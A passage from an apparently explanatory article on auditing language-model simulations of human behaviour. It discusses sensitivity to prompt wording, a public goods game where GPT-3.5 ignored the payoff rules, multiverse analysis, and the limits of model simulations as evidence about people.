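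A narrow distribution can also mislead. In Huang and colleagues' public goods game, GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts even when contributions earned no return. Its choices were stable because it wasn't responding to the rules. A report should therefore include at least one change that ought to alter behaviour, such as doubling the cost of cooperating, and show the model's response beside the spread across wordings.

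The percentiles also describe only the wordings that the researcher sampled. There is no natural population of prompts to sample from, and ten rewrites by one language model may resemble one another more than ten written by different people. A firm that knows how it will use a model can avoid much of this problem by sampling from its own prompts.

### Whether audits are needed at all

Two other objections are about the purpose of audits. The first is that every empirical method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, including experiments with people. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have procedures for handling this. In a *multiverse analysis*, for example, researchers repeat a statistical analysis under every reasonable set of choices and publish all the results. The 192 possible wordings above are a multiverse of prompts, and the researcher samples from it.

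The other objection is that models aren't people, so simulations, however robust, should only suggest hypotheses about human behaviour. Ye and colleagues accept that even a well-audited simulation is weaker evidence than a study of people, and that claims about people need separate validation. The objection doesn't apply to claims about how the model itself behaves, because the model is then the subject of the study.
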